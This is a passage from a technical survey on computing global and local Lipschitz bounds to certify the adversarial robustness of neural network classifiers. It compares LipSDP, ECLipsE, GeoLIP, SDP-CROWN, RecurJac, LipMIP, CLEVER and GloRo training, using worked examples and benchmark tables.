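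Tripling the units from 1,000 to 3,000 made both versions about 26 times slower. The solver has to work with the whole matrix, which has a row for every input and every hidden unit. In a deep network, both the matrix and the list of multipliers grow with the total number of units. Xu and Sivaranjani (2024), in *ECLipsE*, estimate that the running time grows with the fourth power of that total, so doubling it makes the calculation up to 16 times slower.

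LipSDP can also be applied to a deep network by splitting it into blocks, bounding the Lipschitz constant of each block, and multiplying the bounds. With blocks of five layers, Fazlyab and colleagues bounded a network with 500 hidden layers of 100 units each in 12 minutes using LipSDP-Neuron and 4 minutes using LipSDP-Layer. Each split reintroduces some of the looseness that comes from multiplying layer norms.

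They also proposed LipSDP-Network, which adds a multiplier for every pair of hidden units and gives the smallest values, but it is unsound. Wang and colleagues report that Pauli and co-authors showed it can fail to give an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant.

An example with two units shows the error. The pair constraint applies the rule z(u − z) ≥ 0 to the difference between the units' changes. Suppose one unit's input rises from −2 to −1 and its output stays at 0, while the other's input and output both rise from 0 to 0.5. The first unit's input rose by 0.5 more than the second's, but its output rose by 0.5 less, which the pair constraint forbids. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* restates LipSDP with the original set of multipliers, so anyone implementing LipSDP from that paper for triage should restrict T to a diagonal matrix.

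### Solving one layer at a time

The constraints for a layer involve only that layer and the one before it, so most blocks of the large matrix are zero. In *Chordal Sparsity for Lipschitz Constant Estimation of Deep Neural Networks*, Xue, Lindemann and colleagues (2022) used this sparsity to replace the large constraint with an equivalent set of smaller ones. They also added a parameter for tightening the bound further, but Xu and Sivaranjani warn that the result is valid only when this parameter is zero.

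ECLipsE goes through the network from input to output and solves a small problem at each layer. After layer i it keeps a matrix M_i with a useful meaning: producing a change z in that layer's outputs takes an input change whose squared size is at least zᵀM_iz. The product of layer norms keeps a single number for this purpose and so treats all directions alike. ECLipsE starts with the identity matrix, M_0 = I, and updates it by

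M_i = Λ_i − ¼·Λ_i·W_i·M_{i−1}⁻¹·W_iᵀ·Λ_i

where Λ_i is a diagonal matrix of multipliers. At the last layer, L² is the largest value of ‖W_Kz‖²/(zᵀM_{K−1}z) over all nonzero z.

The method has two versions. ECLipsE chooses Λ_i with a small semidefinite program that accounts for the next layer's weights. ECLipsE-Fast ignores the next layer and sets Λ_i to the identity times 2/‖W_i·M_{i−1}⁻¹·W_iᵀ‖, which needs no solver. This choice guarantees a bound no larger than the product of layer norms. For the margin |x| − 1, the product gives a bound of 2, ECLipsE-Fast gives √2 and ECLipsE gives 1, so the certified radii at x = 3 are 1, 1.41 and 2.

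For m units in each of n layers, the cost grows as n·m⁴ for ECLipsE and n·m³ for ECLipsE-Fast. Doubling the depth therefore only doubles the time. Xu and Sivaranjani tested both on a laptop, using random ReLU networks with four inputs and one output. For 80 units per layer, their bounds give the following increases in radius over the product of layer norms:

| Layers | LipSDP-Neuron | ECLipsE | ECLipsE-Fast |
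|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.19 times, 9 s | 1.19 times, 1.4 s | 1.08 times, 0.004 s |
| 20 | 1.31 times, 303 s | 1.31 times, 28 s | 1.14 times, 0.05 s |
| 50 | over 15 min | 1.49 times, 82 s | 1.21 times, 0.09 s |
| 100 | over 15 min | 1.79 times, 157 s | 1.33 times, 0.14 s |

ECLipsE's bounds are almost as tight as LipSDP-Neuron's where both methods finish. Even at 100 layers, though, ECLipsE less than doubles the radius, and the improvement shrinks as layers get wider. With 50 layers, it increased the radius by a factor of 2.6 for 20 units per layer but only 1.3 for 200, where it took 23 minutes. At 300 units per layer, it exceeded the 30-minute limit. ECLipsE-Fast took 16 seconds for 1,000 units per layer and gave a radius 10 per cent larger than the product bound's.

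Random weights may not represent trained ones. Kuang and colleagues compared the methods on a three-layer digit classifier with 100 units per layer, and found that a simpler method, rescaling the units, gave part of the improvement. Dividing a ReLU unit's incoming weights and bias by a positive number and multiplying its outgoing weights by the same number changes the layer norms but not the network's outputs, so an optimiser can search for the scaling that gives the smallest product of norms.

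| Method | Bound | Radius relative to the product | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product of layer norms | 26.78 | 1.00 | not reported |
| Product after rescaling | 21.94 | 1.22 | 31 s |
| ECLipsE | 17.88 | 1.50 | 4 min 46 s |

LipSDP-Neuron gives the same bound however the units are scaled, so its advantage over the plain product of layer norms includes any tightening that rescaling would give the product. Kuang and colleagues argue that the product can be good enough if training keeps it small.

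More recent work has tried to make these bounds tighter and faster to compute. *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) concludes that LipSDP methods, including those that decompose the problem, still scale much worse than the product of layer norms. Kuang and colleagues describe a 2026 method by Biertümpfel and co-authors that adds an exponential-time search to semidefinite programming to partly offset the looseness. This could tighten the bound on small networks, but the computation it needs in the worst case grows much faster.

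### A version for p = ∞

LipSDP bounds the Lipschitz constant for Euclidean changes, and the radius it certifies for images becomes much smaller when converted to p = ∞. Wang and colleagues built GeoLIP to bound the p = ∞ Lipschitz constant directly.

With one hidden layer, the formal constant for p = ∞ comes from choosing each hidden unit to be on or off and each input to move by +1 or −1, so that the output changes as much as possible. The number of combinations doubles with every unit or input added. GeoLIP rewrites the on-off choices as choices of +1 or −1, then replaces every such number with a vector of length 1 and products of numbers with inner products of vectors. This relaxed problem is a semidefinite program whose optimal value is at least the formal constant and, by Grothendieck's inequality, less than 1.783 times it. The certified radius is therefore at least 56 per cent of what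 the formal constant would give.

For deeper networks, GeoLIP uses a matrix inequality like LipSDP's, with an extra multiplier for each input to enforce the limit on its change. The factor of 1.783 is proved only for one hidden layer. Wang and colleagues tested GeoLIP on digit classifiers, bounding the score for the digit 8:

| Network | Product bound | GeoLIP | Largest sampled slope | Increase in radius |
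|---|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer, 16 units | 579 | 185 | 175 | 3.1 times |
| One hidden layer, 256 units | 2,697 | 425 | 307 | 6.3 times |
| Eight layers, 64 units each | 82,370,000 | 8,327 | 1,131 | 9,900 times |

For the smallest network, trying every on-off pattern gave a formal constant of 175, and GeoLIP's bound was within 6 per cent of it. GeoLIP took 22 seconds, 71 seconds and five and a half minutes per class on the three networks. LiPopt, an earlier method based on polynomial optimisation, took 26 and 45 minutes on the two smaller networks and gave bounds 1.4 and 2.4 times as large as GeoLIP's.

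The improvement is much larger than for p = 2 because the p = ∞ product adds so much slack at each layer. The certified radius for the eight-layer network is still small. Even if the bound on a margin were no larger than this bound on one score, a margin of 10 would certify a radius of only 0.0012, about a third of one brightness level out of 255. The true constant is at least the largest sampled slope, so no global bound could increase that radius by more than a factor of about 7.

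### Semidefinite bounds inside bound propagation

Bound propagation is the quick, sound check used inside branch-and-bound verifiers such as α,β-CROWN. For each query, it constructs a linear function of the input that lies below the margin throughout the ball around x. If the function's minimum over the ball is positive, the network is robust there. *SDP-CROWN* (Chiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) explains that the method works well for p = ∞ but can be very loose for p = 2, because it encloses the Euclidean ball in a box to construct the linear function. In n dimensions, the box's corners are √n times as far from x as the ball's surface.

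For the margin 1.5 − ReLU(x_1) − ReLU(x_2) at the point (0, 0) with ε = 1, bound propagation replaces each −ReLU(x_i) with the linear lower bound −½x_i − ½ on the interval from −1 to 1. The resulting lower bound on the margin is 0.5 − ½x_1 − ½x_2. Its minimum over the unit disc is −0.21, so the query stays undecided. The combined offset of −1 is necessary only at corners of the square, which are outside the disc.

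SDP-CROWN keeps the slopes and recalculates the offset for the disc alone. A semidefinite relaxation of this smaller problem has a closed-form solution with one extra parameter per layer, whereas a full semidefinite verifier needs about n² parameters for a layer of n units. In the example, the offset improves from −1 to −0.71. The lower bound on the margin becomes 0.09, which is exact and certifies the query. A Lipschitz check also certifies it, because the product bound of √2 gives a radius of 1.5/√2, or about 1.06.

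Chiu and colleagues compared these methods for p = 2 on the first 200 test images of two datasets, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs). Their product bound uses the last layer's weights separately for each pair of classes. α-CROWN is bound propagation with optimised slopes, and β-CROWN adds branch and bound. The table gives verified robust accuracy on five of the nine networks. The times for the product bound and LipSDP are one-off totals, and the other times are averages per image.

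| Network and ε | Limit from attacks | Product | LipSDP | α-CROWN | β-CROWN | SDP-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected, 1.0 | 54% | 29%, 0.02 s | 30.5%, 62 s | 1.5%, 1.2 s | 36%, 302 s | 32.5%, 2.5 s |
| MNIST, ConvSmall, 0.3 | 84.5% | 77.5%, 0.1 s | 78.5%, 0.9 h | 0%, 17 s | 16%, 257 s | 81.5%, 12 s |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-A, 24/255 | 55.5% | 39%, 0.2 s | 39%, 1.7 h | 7.5%, 3.8 s | 20%, 201 s | 49%, 12 s |
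| CIFAR-10, CNN-C, 24/255 | 47% | 36.5%, 0.2 s | 38.5%, 1 h | 24.5%, 5.8 s | 35.5%, 63 s | 42.5%, 10 s |
| CIFAR-10, ConvLarge, 8/255 | 72.5% | 47.5%, 1.2 s | too slow | 2.5%, 47 s | 5%, 289 s | 63.5%, 73 s |

The product of layer norms certified more images than β-CROWN on every network except the fully connected one, and took about a second or less. This comparison favours Lipschitz methods, because Chiu and colleagues retrained all the networks to have a small global bound. Without that retraining, the product might certify nothing. The retraining also leaves LipSDP little to improve, and LipSDP certified at most two percentage points more than the product.

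SDP-CROWN certified more images than the Lipschitz methods on all nine networks. It checks only the region around each image rather than the whole input space. On the fully connected network, a full semidefinite verifier certified even more, 53 per cent, but took about 0.3 hours per image.

### When the one-off computation pays

On these networks, computing the product of layer norms before running SDP-CROWN saves much more time than it takes. On ConvLarge, attacks fail on 145 of the 200 images, so these might be certified. The product certifies 95 of them in 1.2 seconds and leaves 50 for SDP-CROWN. SDP-CROWN averages 73 seconds per image, so this saves about 1.9 hours.

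A semidefinite bound has to justify its extra time through the additional queries it settles. If it takes C seconds, settles an extra share s of the batch, and each of those queries would otherwise take t seconds, it saves time only when the batch has more than C/(s·t) queries. The figures from Chiu and colleagues give these break-even sizes for adding LipSDP after the product:

| Network | Extra images settled, of 200 | Break-even batch before SDP-CROWN | Break-even batch before β-CROWN |
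|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 3 | 1,650 | 14 |
| MNIST, ConvSmall | 2 | 27,000 | 1,260 |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-C | 4 | 18,000 | 2,860 |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-A | 0 | none | none |

These sizes are rough because they depend on two to four images, but they show how much the choice of next verifier matters. With ConvSmall, a single pass through MNIST's 10,000 test images would save less than the 0.9 hours LipSDP takes if SDP-CROWN came next, but more than that if β-CROWN did.

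The share s depends on how many images have margins between the two bounds' thresholds. For the digit classifier that Kuang and colleagues tested, the √2 formula at ε = 0.1 requires a margin above 3.79 with the product bound and above 2.53 with ECLipsE, so the extra five minutes help only with images whose margins lie between those values. A program can count these images in a small sample, but only after running ECLipsE, because the lower threshold depends on the ECLipsE bound.

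For fully connected networks, ECLipsE-Fast largely avoids this problem. It took 0.6 seconds on a network with 50 layers of 200 units, and its bound is never larger than the product. Its matrix M_{K−1} doesn't depend on the last layer's weights, so one pass through the hidden layers is enough for every pair of classes. The bound for the margin between classes c and j is the square root of (w_c − w_j)·M_{K−1}⁻¹·(w_c − w_j)ᵀ, where w_c and w_j are the last layer's rows of weights for those classes. Convolutional networks are harder because ECLipsE-Fast needs each convolution written out as a full matrix.

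## Local Lipschitz bounds

A local Lipschitz bound covers only the inputs within a distance R of x. It is often smaller than a global bound because part of the network may be unaffected by any change that small. However, each new x requires computing a new bound.

### Units that stay constant near x

If the input to a ReLU unit stays negative everywhere in the region, the unit outputs zero throughout, so the weights leading into and out of it can't affect how far the network's output moves. *Training Certifiably Robust Neural Networks with Efficient Local Lipschitz Bounds* (Huang, Zhang et al.) deletes the corresponding rows and columns from the weight matrices and multiplies the Euclidean norms of what remains. Deleting a row or column never increases a matrix's largest singular value, so the resulting bound is never larger than the product of layer norms.

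The method finds the constant units by computing, layer by layer, a lower and an upper limit for each unit's input. Huang and colleagues also cap each ReLU's output at a threshold θ, which they adjust during training. A unit is then constant if its input stays below 0 or above θ.

Their worked example is a network with three inputs, two hidden layers of three units and one output. Each hidden layer multiplies its three inputs by 3, 2 and 1 and limits the results to between 0 and 1. The output is the sum of the last three values. The layer norms are 3, 3 and √3, so the global bound is 9√3, or about 15.6. For the input x = (1, −1, 0) and Euclidean perturbations of size up to 0.1, the units take these values:

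| Unit | Input, first layer | Output, first layer | Input, second layer | Output, second layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 to 3.3 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | −2.2 to −1.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | −0.1 to 0.1 | 0 to 0.1 | 0 to 0.1 | 0 to 0.1 |

Only the third unit in each layer can vary. Deleting the other two leaves weights of 1, 1 and 1, so the local bound is 1. If the output is the margin, its value at x is 1, and the global bound certifies a radius of 1/15.6, or 0.064. Dividing the margin by the local bound gives 1, but the local bound holds only within 0.1 of x, so it certifies a radius of 0.1.

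Units that stay on are harder to use because they pass changes on unaltered, so a program can't delete them. It could merge the weight matrices on either side of them, but it would then have to bound the merged and unmerged parts separately and add the results. The sum can exceed the global bound.

Deleting constant units doesn't make a very large bound small enough to be useful. On a CIFAR-10 network with six convolutional and two fully connected layers, trained in the ordinary way, deleting them reduced the bound from 1.52 billion to 0.48 billion, which was still too large to certify any of the test images.

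### The region and the radius depend on each other

A local bound is a function of R, so the formula for the certified radius becomes

min(R, m/L(R))

where m is the margin at x. With several rivals, the smallest m_j/L_j(R) replaces m/L(R). A small region keeps L(R) low but caps the radius at R. A larger region raises the cap but lets more units switch, which increases L(R). The example network shows both effects:

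| R | L(R) | 1/L(R) | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 1 | 1 | 0.10 |
| 0.66 | 1 | 1 | 0.66 |
| 0.80 | 3 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 0.95 | 12.7 | 0.079 | 0.079 |
| 1.10 | 15.6 | 0.064 | 0.064 |

The best choice is R = 2/3, the largest value for which the first unit's input can't fall below 1. The certified radius is then 0.67, about ten times the radius the global bound certifies. The output first falls to zero at a distance of 1.

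Some of that tenfold gain only makes up for a loss caused by the cap on the units. Without the cap, the output at x would be 9 instead of 1, the global bound would certify a radius of 0.58, and the best local bound would certify 0.71.

As R grows, m/L(R) can only fall or stay level, so the largest certified radius lies where it crosses R. A program can find the crossing by bisection:

1. Start with the radius a from the global bound, which is already certified. For the ceiling b, divide the margin by the dual norm of its gradient at x, since no valid local bound can be smaller than the slope at x itself.
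2. Compute L(R) for R halfway between a and b.
3. If m/L(R) is at least R, then R is certified. Raise a to R, and lower b to m/L(R) if that is smaller.
4. Otherwise m/L(R) is certified. Raise a to that value if it is larger, and lower b to R.
5. Repeat until a and b are close enough, and return a.

Some methods occasionally give a smaller bound for a region than for another region inside it. A bound for a region also holds for every region inside it, so the program can use the smaller bound for both.

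Triage at a single ε doesn't require a search over R. The program sets R = ε and checks whether m is greater than ε·L(ε), because a smaller region couldn't certify ε and a larger one wouldn't lower the bound. The search is useful when a batch contains several values of ε for the same input, or when the user wants the radius itself.

A local check at even one value of R takes much more computation than a global check. A global bound is computed once per network, and each input then needs only a forward pass and a division. A local bound needs new limits for every unit and new norms for the reduced matrices for each input and each R. These norms can't be stored and reused because different images switch off different units. On the six-convolution network, power iteration took between 355 and 928 rounds on average to converge, depending on the layer.

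### Bounding the gradient

Even with units deleted, the product still combines the worst case from each layer, though these may not occur together. Bounding the gradient of the whole network partly avoids this problem. If no unit can switch within the region, the gradient is constant there and the program can compute it exactly. Each unit that might switch adds an unknown factor between 0 and 1, and the program must find the gradient's largest dual norm over all values of these factors.

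The two-input network used earlier to test the product bound has the margin ReLU(x_1 + x_2) − ReLU(x_1 − x_2). At the input (0.3, 0.5), the first unit's input is 0.8, the second's is −0.2, and the margin is 0.8. Under p = ∞ with R between 0.1 and 0.4, the first unit stays on and the second may switch. The gradient is (1 − d, 1 + d), where d is 0 when the second unit is off and 1 when it is on. The entries have maxima of 1 and 2, which add up to 3, but these maxima occur at different values of d, and the entries always sum to 2.

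| Method | Bound on the margin's slope | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| Product of layer norms | 4 | 0.20 |
| Each gradient entry bounded separately | 3 | 0.27 |
| Sum of the entries bounded as a whole | 2 | 0.40 |

The two scores first tie at a distance of 0.4, so no valid Lipschitz bound could certify more.

*Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) introduced Fast-Lip, which computes a separate range for each entry of the gradient and carries these ranges from layer to layer. The ranges widen quickly with depth. *RecurJac* (Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh, 2018) reports that Fast-Lip gives useful robustness radii only for networks with fewer than four layers.

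RecurJac reduces this widening. Where possible, it uses the ranges already computed for some layers to identify which setting of an uncertain unit gives the worst case. It then fixes the unit at that setting, absorbs it into the neighbouring weight matrix, and continues as if the network were shallower. For a network with H layers, this takes at most H times as long as Fast-Lip. Zhang and colleagues report local bounds up to a hundred times smaller than those of non-recursive methods. RecurJac also works for smooth activation functions such as the sigmoid and tanh.

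Neither method tracks how the entries depend on each other when an entry's sign is unknown. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Efficiently Computing Local Lipschitz Constants of Neural Networks via Bound Propagation*, track these dependencies by applying linear bound propagation to the gradient calculation. An uncertain ReLU multiplies a gradient value J by an unknown factor between 0 and 1. If J can be anywhere from −1.5 to 1.5, RecurJac bounds the result between −1.5 and 1.5 whatever J is. Shi and colleagues bound it between 0.5J − 0.75 and 0.5J + 0.75, which halves the gap, and they prove that no other pair of lines is tighter. Because these bounds still contain J, terms from different entries can cancel later, as the terms in d do in the example.

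If time remains, the method splits the region according to whether a chosen ReLU is on or off, bounds each part, and keeps the larger result. On a small network with 16 inputs and three layers, Shi and colleagues measured how the bounds for p = ∞ grow with the size of the region. The product of layer norms was 33.02. LipMIP, an exact method, had a time limit of 1,000 seconds.

| R | Exact (LipMIP) | RecurJac | Shi, no splitting | Shi, with splitting |
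|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 15.49 | 15.49 | 15.49 | 15.49 |
| 0.05 | 15.71 | 16.17 | 16.00 | 15.82 |
| 0.1 | timed out | 20.25 | 17.45 | 16.30 |
| 0.2 | timed out | 65.28 | 40.34 | 32.70 |

These numbers bound all the scores together, so for p = ∞ the radius is the smaller of R and m/(2L). For an input with a margin of 4, the product certifies a radius of 0.061. The bound without splitting certifies 0.1 at R = 0.1 but only 0.050 at R = 0.2, where the bound is larger than the product. A program should therefore compute both bounds and keep the smaller bound.

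On image classifiers, the method reduces the bound much more. Shi and colleagues averaged these values over the first 100 test images, without splitting:

| Network | Product | RecurJac | Shi | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 3 fully connected layers | 3,257 | 1,091 | 688 | 5 s |
| MNIST, 4 layers, convolutional | 80,240 | 12,515 | 5,473 | 8 s |
| CIFAR-10, 4 layers | 1.7 million | 79,275 | 18,638 | 11 s |
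| CIFAR-10, 6 layers | 365 million | 12.5 million | 1.05 million | 30 s |
| TinyImageNet, 6 layers | 87 million | 714,189 | 25,096 | 137 s |

For the last network, the bound is about 3,500 times smaller than the product, but the certified radii are still very small. On the convolutional MNIST network, a margin of 10 certifies a radius of 0.0009, less than a quarter of one step on the 0–255 brightness scale. Computing the bound for all 10,000 MNIST test images at a single value of R would take 23 hours, at 8 seconds per image. Shi and colleagues also say the method is hard to scale to networks with tens of convolutional layers and may become much looser for p = 2.

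Changing the network is another way to tighten these bounds. Han and Kim (2025), in *Lipschitz-Aware Linearity Grafting for Certified Robustness*, replace selected uncertain ReLUs with linear functions, whose slope is known, and then fine-tune the network. They state that the replacement can't increase the true local constant if the new slope is at most 1, but it sometimes can. The function ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) equals x and has slope 1, but replacing its second ReLU with the identity gives ReLU(x) + x, which has slope 2 for positive x. A certificate computed before the change is therefore no longer valid.

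### Computing the exact constant

LipMIP, the method in *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks*, finds the largest gradient norm in the region exactly, for p = 1 and p = ∞. It describes both the forward pass and the gradient calculation by linear inequalities. Each ReLU that might switch gets a variable a that must be 0 or 1, and the gradient passing through it is a·J. If J lies between l and u, where l is negative and u positive, four inequalities force the result y to equal a·J:

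- l·a ≤ y ≤ u·a, which makes y zero when a = 0
- J − u·(1 − a) ≤ y ≤ J − l·(1 − a), which makes y equal to J when a = 1

An integer programming solver then maximises the norm. This takes exponential time in the worst case, and even approximating the constant is hard. If the solver stops early, its current upper limit is still a valid bound, but it may be very loose. On the MNIST fully connected network that Shi and colleagues tested, LipMIP's upper limit after two minutes was 14,219, more than four times the plain product.

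LipMIP is most useful for measuring the error of faster methods. Jordan and Dimakis, who developed it, trained small networks to distinguish the digits 1 and 7 and compared several methods for p = ∞ and R = 0.1. The last column applies when m/L, rather than R, sets the radius.

| Method | Time | L compared with the exact constant | Radius compared with the exact constant's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product of layer norms | under 1 ms | 3.13 times | 0.32 times |
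| LipSDP-Network | 21 s | 2.14 times | 0.47 times |
| Fast-Lip | 0.002 s | 1.63 times | 0.61 times |
| LipMIP with fractional a | 0.2 s | 1.39 times | 0.72 times |
| LipMIP | 69 s | 1 | 1 |
| CLEVER | 21 s | 0.63 times | 1.59 times |

The product and LipSDP figures are Euclidean bounds converted to p = ∞, which puts both at a disadvantage. LipSDP-Network is the unsound version of LipSDP. Fast-Lip did well here because the region was small. On networks with 10 inputs, when the region was the whole unit cube, Fast-Lip's bound was 4.9 times the exact constant and LipSDP's was 1.4 times.

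The 100-class test mentioned earlier used LipMIP for both the separate bounds and the combined one. For the combined bound, LipMIP treats the choice of rival as another variable and finds the largest constant over all rivals in one run. Jordan and Dimakis trained one network in each of ten trials, with 8 inputs and three hidden layers of 40 units. They examined 20 random data points per network, with R = 0.1 and p = ∞. The joint run gave 350 in about 6 seconds, and the separate runs gave 72 in 98 seconds.

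The loss in radius may be much smaller than these two values suggest. The paper's formula for the separate runs uses the smallest constant among the rivals, but a certificate can't divide every margin by that constant. The joint run uses the largest constant. If the closest rival also has the largest constant, the joint run gives the same radius as the separate runs. At worst, its radius is about 4.9 times smaller.

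The two kinds of run also work well in sequence. At a given ε, the joint value of 350 rules out every rival whose margin is above 350ε, so only the remaining rivals need separate runs, which take roughly one second each.

### Estimates from sampled gradients

CLEVER estimates the local Lipschitz constant by sampling the gradient at random points in the region, rather than bounding it. Its score is the smaller of R and the margin divided by the estimated constant. In the tests on the digits 1 and 7, the estimate was on average 37 per cent too low, so the score was about 59 per cent larger than the radius the exact constant would give. On the networks with 10 inputs, the estimate was 28 per cent too high. Dividing every score by a fixed safety factor therefore wouldn't make CLEVER a sound method.

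Goodfellow (2018) points out in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound". The error is much worse for some networks with gradient masking, where the gradients are uninformative even though small changes to the input can still alter the output. For example, if a program rounds each pixel to one of eight levels before passing the image to the network, nearly every sampled gradient is zero, so CLEVER's score rises to R. But a small change that pushes many pixels across a rounding threshold may still change the label.

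In reply, Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *On Extensions of CLEVER*, replaced rounding and similar steps with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. They tested this on a 121-layer network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The change makes CLEVER usable on networks with such steps, but the result is still an estimate.

CLEVER can therefore help order queries but can't decide them. A program could send queries with high scores to a stronger verifier first and spend more time attacking those with low scores. A wrong score would then waste time but wouldn't produce a wrong answer. But CLEVER's default settings use 512,000 gradient evaluations per input. Dividing the margin by the gradient norm at x takes only one evaluation, though it gives a rougher ordering.

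### Bounding the margin directly

Linear bound propagation can also check a query directly, without a Lipschitz constant. Weng and colleagues introduced an early version, Fast-Lin, alongside Fast-Lip. Fast-Lin encloses each uncertain ReLU between two parallel lines. On small networks, the radii from the two methods were within a factor of 2 to 3 of the exact radii, and the methods ran more than 10,000 times faster than the exact solver Reluplex.

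For a single query under p = ∞, the direct check should come first. RecurJac and the method of Shi and colleagues both begin by computing bounds on the input of every hidden unit, usually by linear bound propagation. Bounding the margin then takes only one more pass, while bounding the gradient requires a second calculation through all the layers.

The direct check is often tighter as well, because it doesn't assume that the margin falls at its steepest rate over the whole radius. For example, as x increases from 0, the margin 2 − 3·ReLU(x − 0.5) stays at 2 until x reaches 0.5, then falls with slope 3 and reaches zero at 1.17. Linear bound propagation at x = 0 certifies every radius below 1.17. A local Lipschitz bound is 3 for any region that extends past 0.5, so it certifies a radius of only 0.67.

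A local Lipschitz bound can also certify a larger radius than the direct method. For the two-input network at (0.3, 0.5), the direct lower bound on the margin is 0.9 − 3ε for ε between 0.1 and 0.4, which certifies radii below 0.3. Bounding the sum of the gradient's entries certified 0.4. The direct method certifies a smaller radius here because its straight line lies below the second unit's true contribution at the worst point in the ball. A local Lipschitz check may therefore still be worth running on a query that the direct check leaves undecided, if the network is small enough for it to take less computation than branch and bound.

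A local Lipschitz bound is more clearly useful when many queries fall in the same region. It limits how much the margin can change between any two inputs there, not just between x and another input. If an input y lies at distance s from x, the certified radius of y is the smaller of R − s and m(y)/L(R), which takes one forward pass to compute. Successive frames from a fixed camera might be close enough to share a bound. The bound also stays valid if an operator changes the decision threshold of a two-class network, since that alters the margin but not its slope.

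In the comparison with SDP-CROWN for p = 2, direct bound propagation often certified fewer images than the product of layer norms. At any ε, Huang and colleagues' method certifies every image that the product does and may certify more.

Gradient bounds can also be used to verify properties that have no single ε, such as monotonicity. Shi and colleagues trained a network to predict from census data whether a person has a high income, then tested whether its high-income score always rises with a given feature. For each of 100 people, they let one feature vary over its full range and checked whether the corresponding gradient entry stayed positive. Their method proved this for working hours in 98 per cent of cases, for education in 58 per cent and for age in 40 per cent. RecurJac's looser bounds proved it in 95, 55 and 32 per cent.

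## Networks trained to have a small Lipschitz bound

Developers can train a network to have a small global Lipschitz bound, rather than compute a tighter local bound for every input. One forward pass per image can then certify a large share of a standard test set, though the network usually classifies fewer images correctly than one trained without this constraint.

### An extra output for uncertified inputs

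Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, built the Lipschitz check into the network itself. Their GloRo networks have the usual class scores and one more output, ⊥, which means "not certified". If c is the predicted class, the score of ⊥ is

f_⊥(x) = max over j ≠ c of (f_j(x) + ε·L_j)

where L_j bounds the Lipschitz constant of the margin between c and j. This score exceeds f_c(x) exactly when ε·L_j exceeds m_j(x) for at least one rival, which means that ε exceeds r(x). The network therefore predicts a class when the Lipschitz check certifies x at ε, and ⊥ when it doesn't. In the simplest version, L_j is the sum of separate bounds for the two scores, which can be larger than a bound on their difference.

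Training can use cross-entropy, the standard loss for classifiers, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the softmax gives to the correct label. Since ⊥ is never the correct label, a high score for ⊥ raises the loss. For example, suppose ε = 0.3 and a network correctly scores an image 3 for "cat" and 1 for "dog", with a bound of 8 on the margin:

| Change to the network | Cat | Dog | Bound | ⊥ | Loss without ⊥ | Loss with ⊥ |
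|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 1 | 8 | 3.4 | 0.13 | 0.97 |
| All scores multiplied by 10 | 30 | 10 | 80 | 34 | almost 0 | 4.02 |
| Bound halved | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2.2 | 0.13 | 0.46 |

In ordinary training, larger scores lower the loss without changing the certified radius, and a smaller Lipschitz bound does not lower the loss. With ⊥ in the network, enlarging the scores of an uncertified image raises the loss, and reducing the bound lowers it.

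Leino and colleagues got better results from a loss that combines ordinary cross-entropy with a penalty on the difference between the network's output probabilities with and without ⊥. A weight λ sets the balance between accuracy and robustness.

The program recomputes the bound, which is the product of the layer norms for p = 2, at every training step. To save time, it runs only a few rounds of power iteration per step, starting from the previous step's result. This may underestimate the norms, which is harmless if the program computes a true upper bound after training.

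### What a global bound can achieve in principle

A global bound has to cover the steepest part of a network, even if no image lies near it. Leino and colleagues prove that this need not lower the best achievable verified accuracy. For any finite set of inputs that a two-class network certifies at ε using local Lipschitz constants, there is another function that gives them the same labels and certifies them all at ε using its global constant. The result also holds for more than two classes.

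Two certified inputs with different labels must be more than 2ε apart, because otherwise the point halfway between them would lie within ε of both and would need both labels. The proof assigns every point in space the label of the nearest input in the set. It then defines g(x) as the distance from x to the boundary between the two labels, positive on one side and negative on the other.

A distance can't change faster than x moves, so the Lipschitz constant of g is 1. Each point on the boundary is equally far from the nearest input of each label. If an input in the set were within ε of the boundary, it would be within 2ε of an input with the other label, which is impossible. So |g| is greater than ε at every input in the set, and g certifies them all.

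This theorem guarantees that a suitable function exists, but a given network may not have a useful global bound. Suppose a network's margin equals x between −5 and 5 but has slope 100 further out, and the data points are at −2 and 2. A local bound of 1 certifies a radius of 2 at both points, while the global bound of 100 certifies only 0.02. The function g(x) = x would certify 2 with its global bound, but its existence doesn't improve the global bound of the steeper network that has already been trained.

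Building g also requires knowing the labels of all inputs in advance, including test inputs, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that training will find such a network. Leino and colleagues acknowledge this and add that the computed bound may be too loose even when the network's true global Lipschitz constant is small enough.

### Accuracy and speed in 2021

Leino and colleagues compared GloRo networks with ordinarily trained networks of the same architectures, for Euclidean perturbations. Accuracy under attack is the share of images the network still classifies correctly after PGD, an attack that follows the gradient to search for a perturbation that changes the label.

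| Dataset and ε | Training | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Verified robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 1.58 | ordinary | 99.0% | 45.4% | 0% |
| MNIST, 1.58 | GloRo | 97.0% | 81.9% | 62.8% |
| CIFAR-10, 36/255 | ordinary | 85.7% | 31.9% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10, 36/255 | GloRo | 77.0% | 69.2% | 58.4% |
| TinyImageNet, 36/255 | ordinary | 35.9% | 19.4% | 0% |
| TinyImageNet, 36/255 | GloRo | 35.5% | 32.3% | 22.4% |

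On CIFAR-10, GloRo training lowered ordinary accuracy by almost nine percentage points. BCP, a training method that uses local Lipschitz bounds, reached verified robust accuracies of 47.9, 51.3 and 20.1 per cent on the three datasets. GloRo's verified robust accuracy was higher on all three, even though it uses a global bound.

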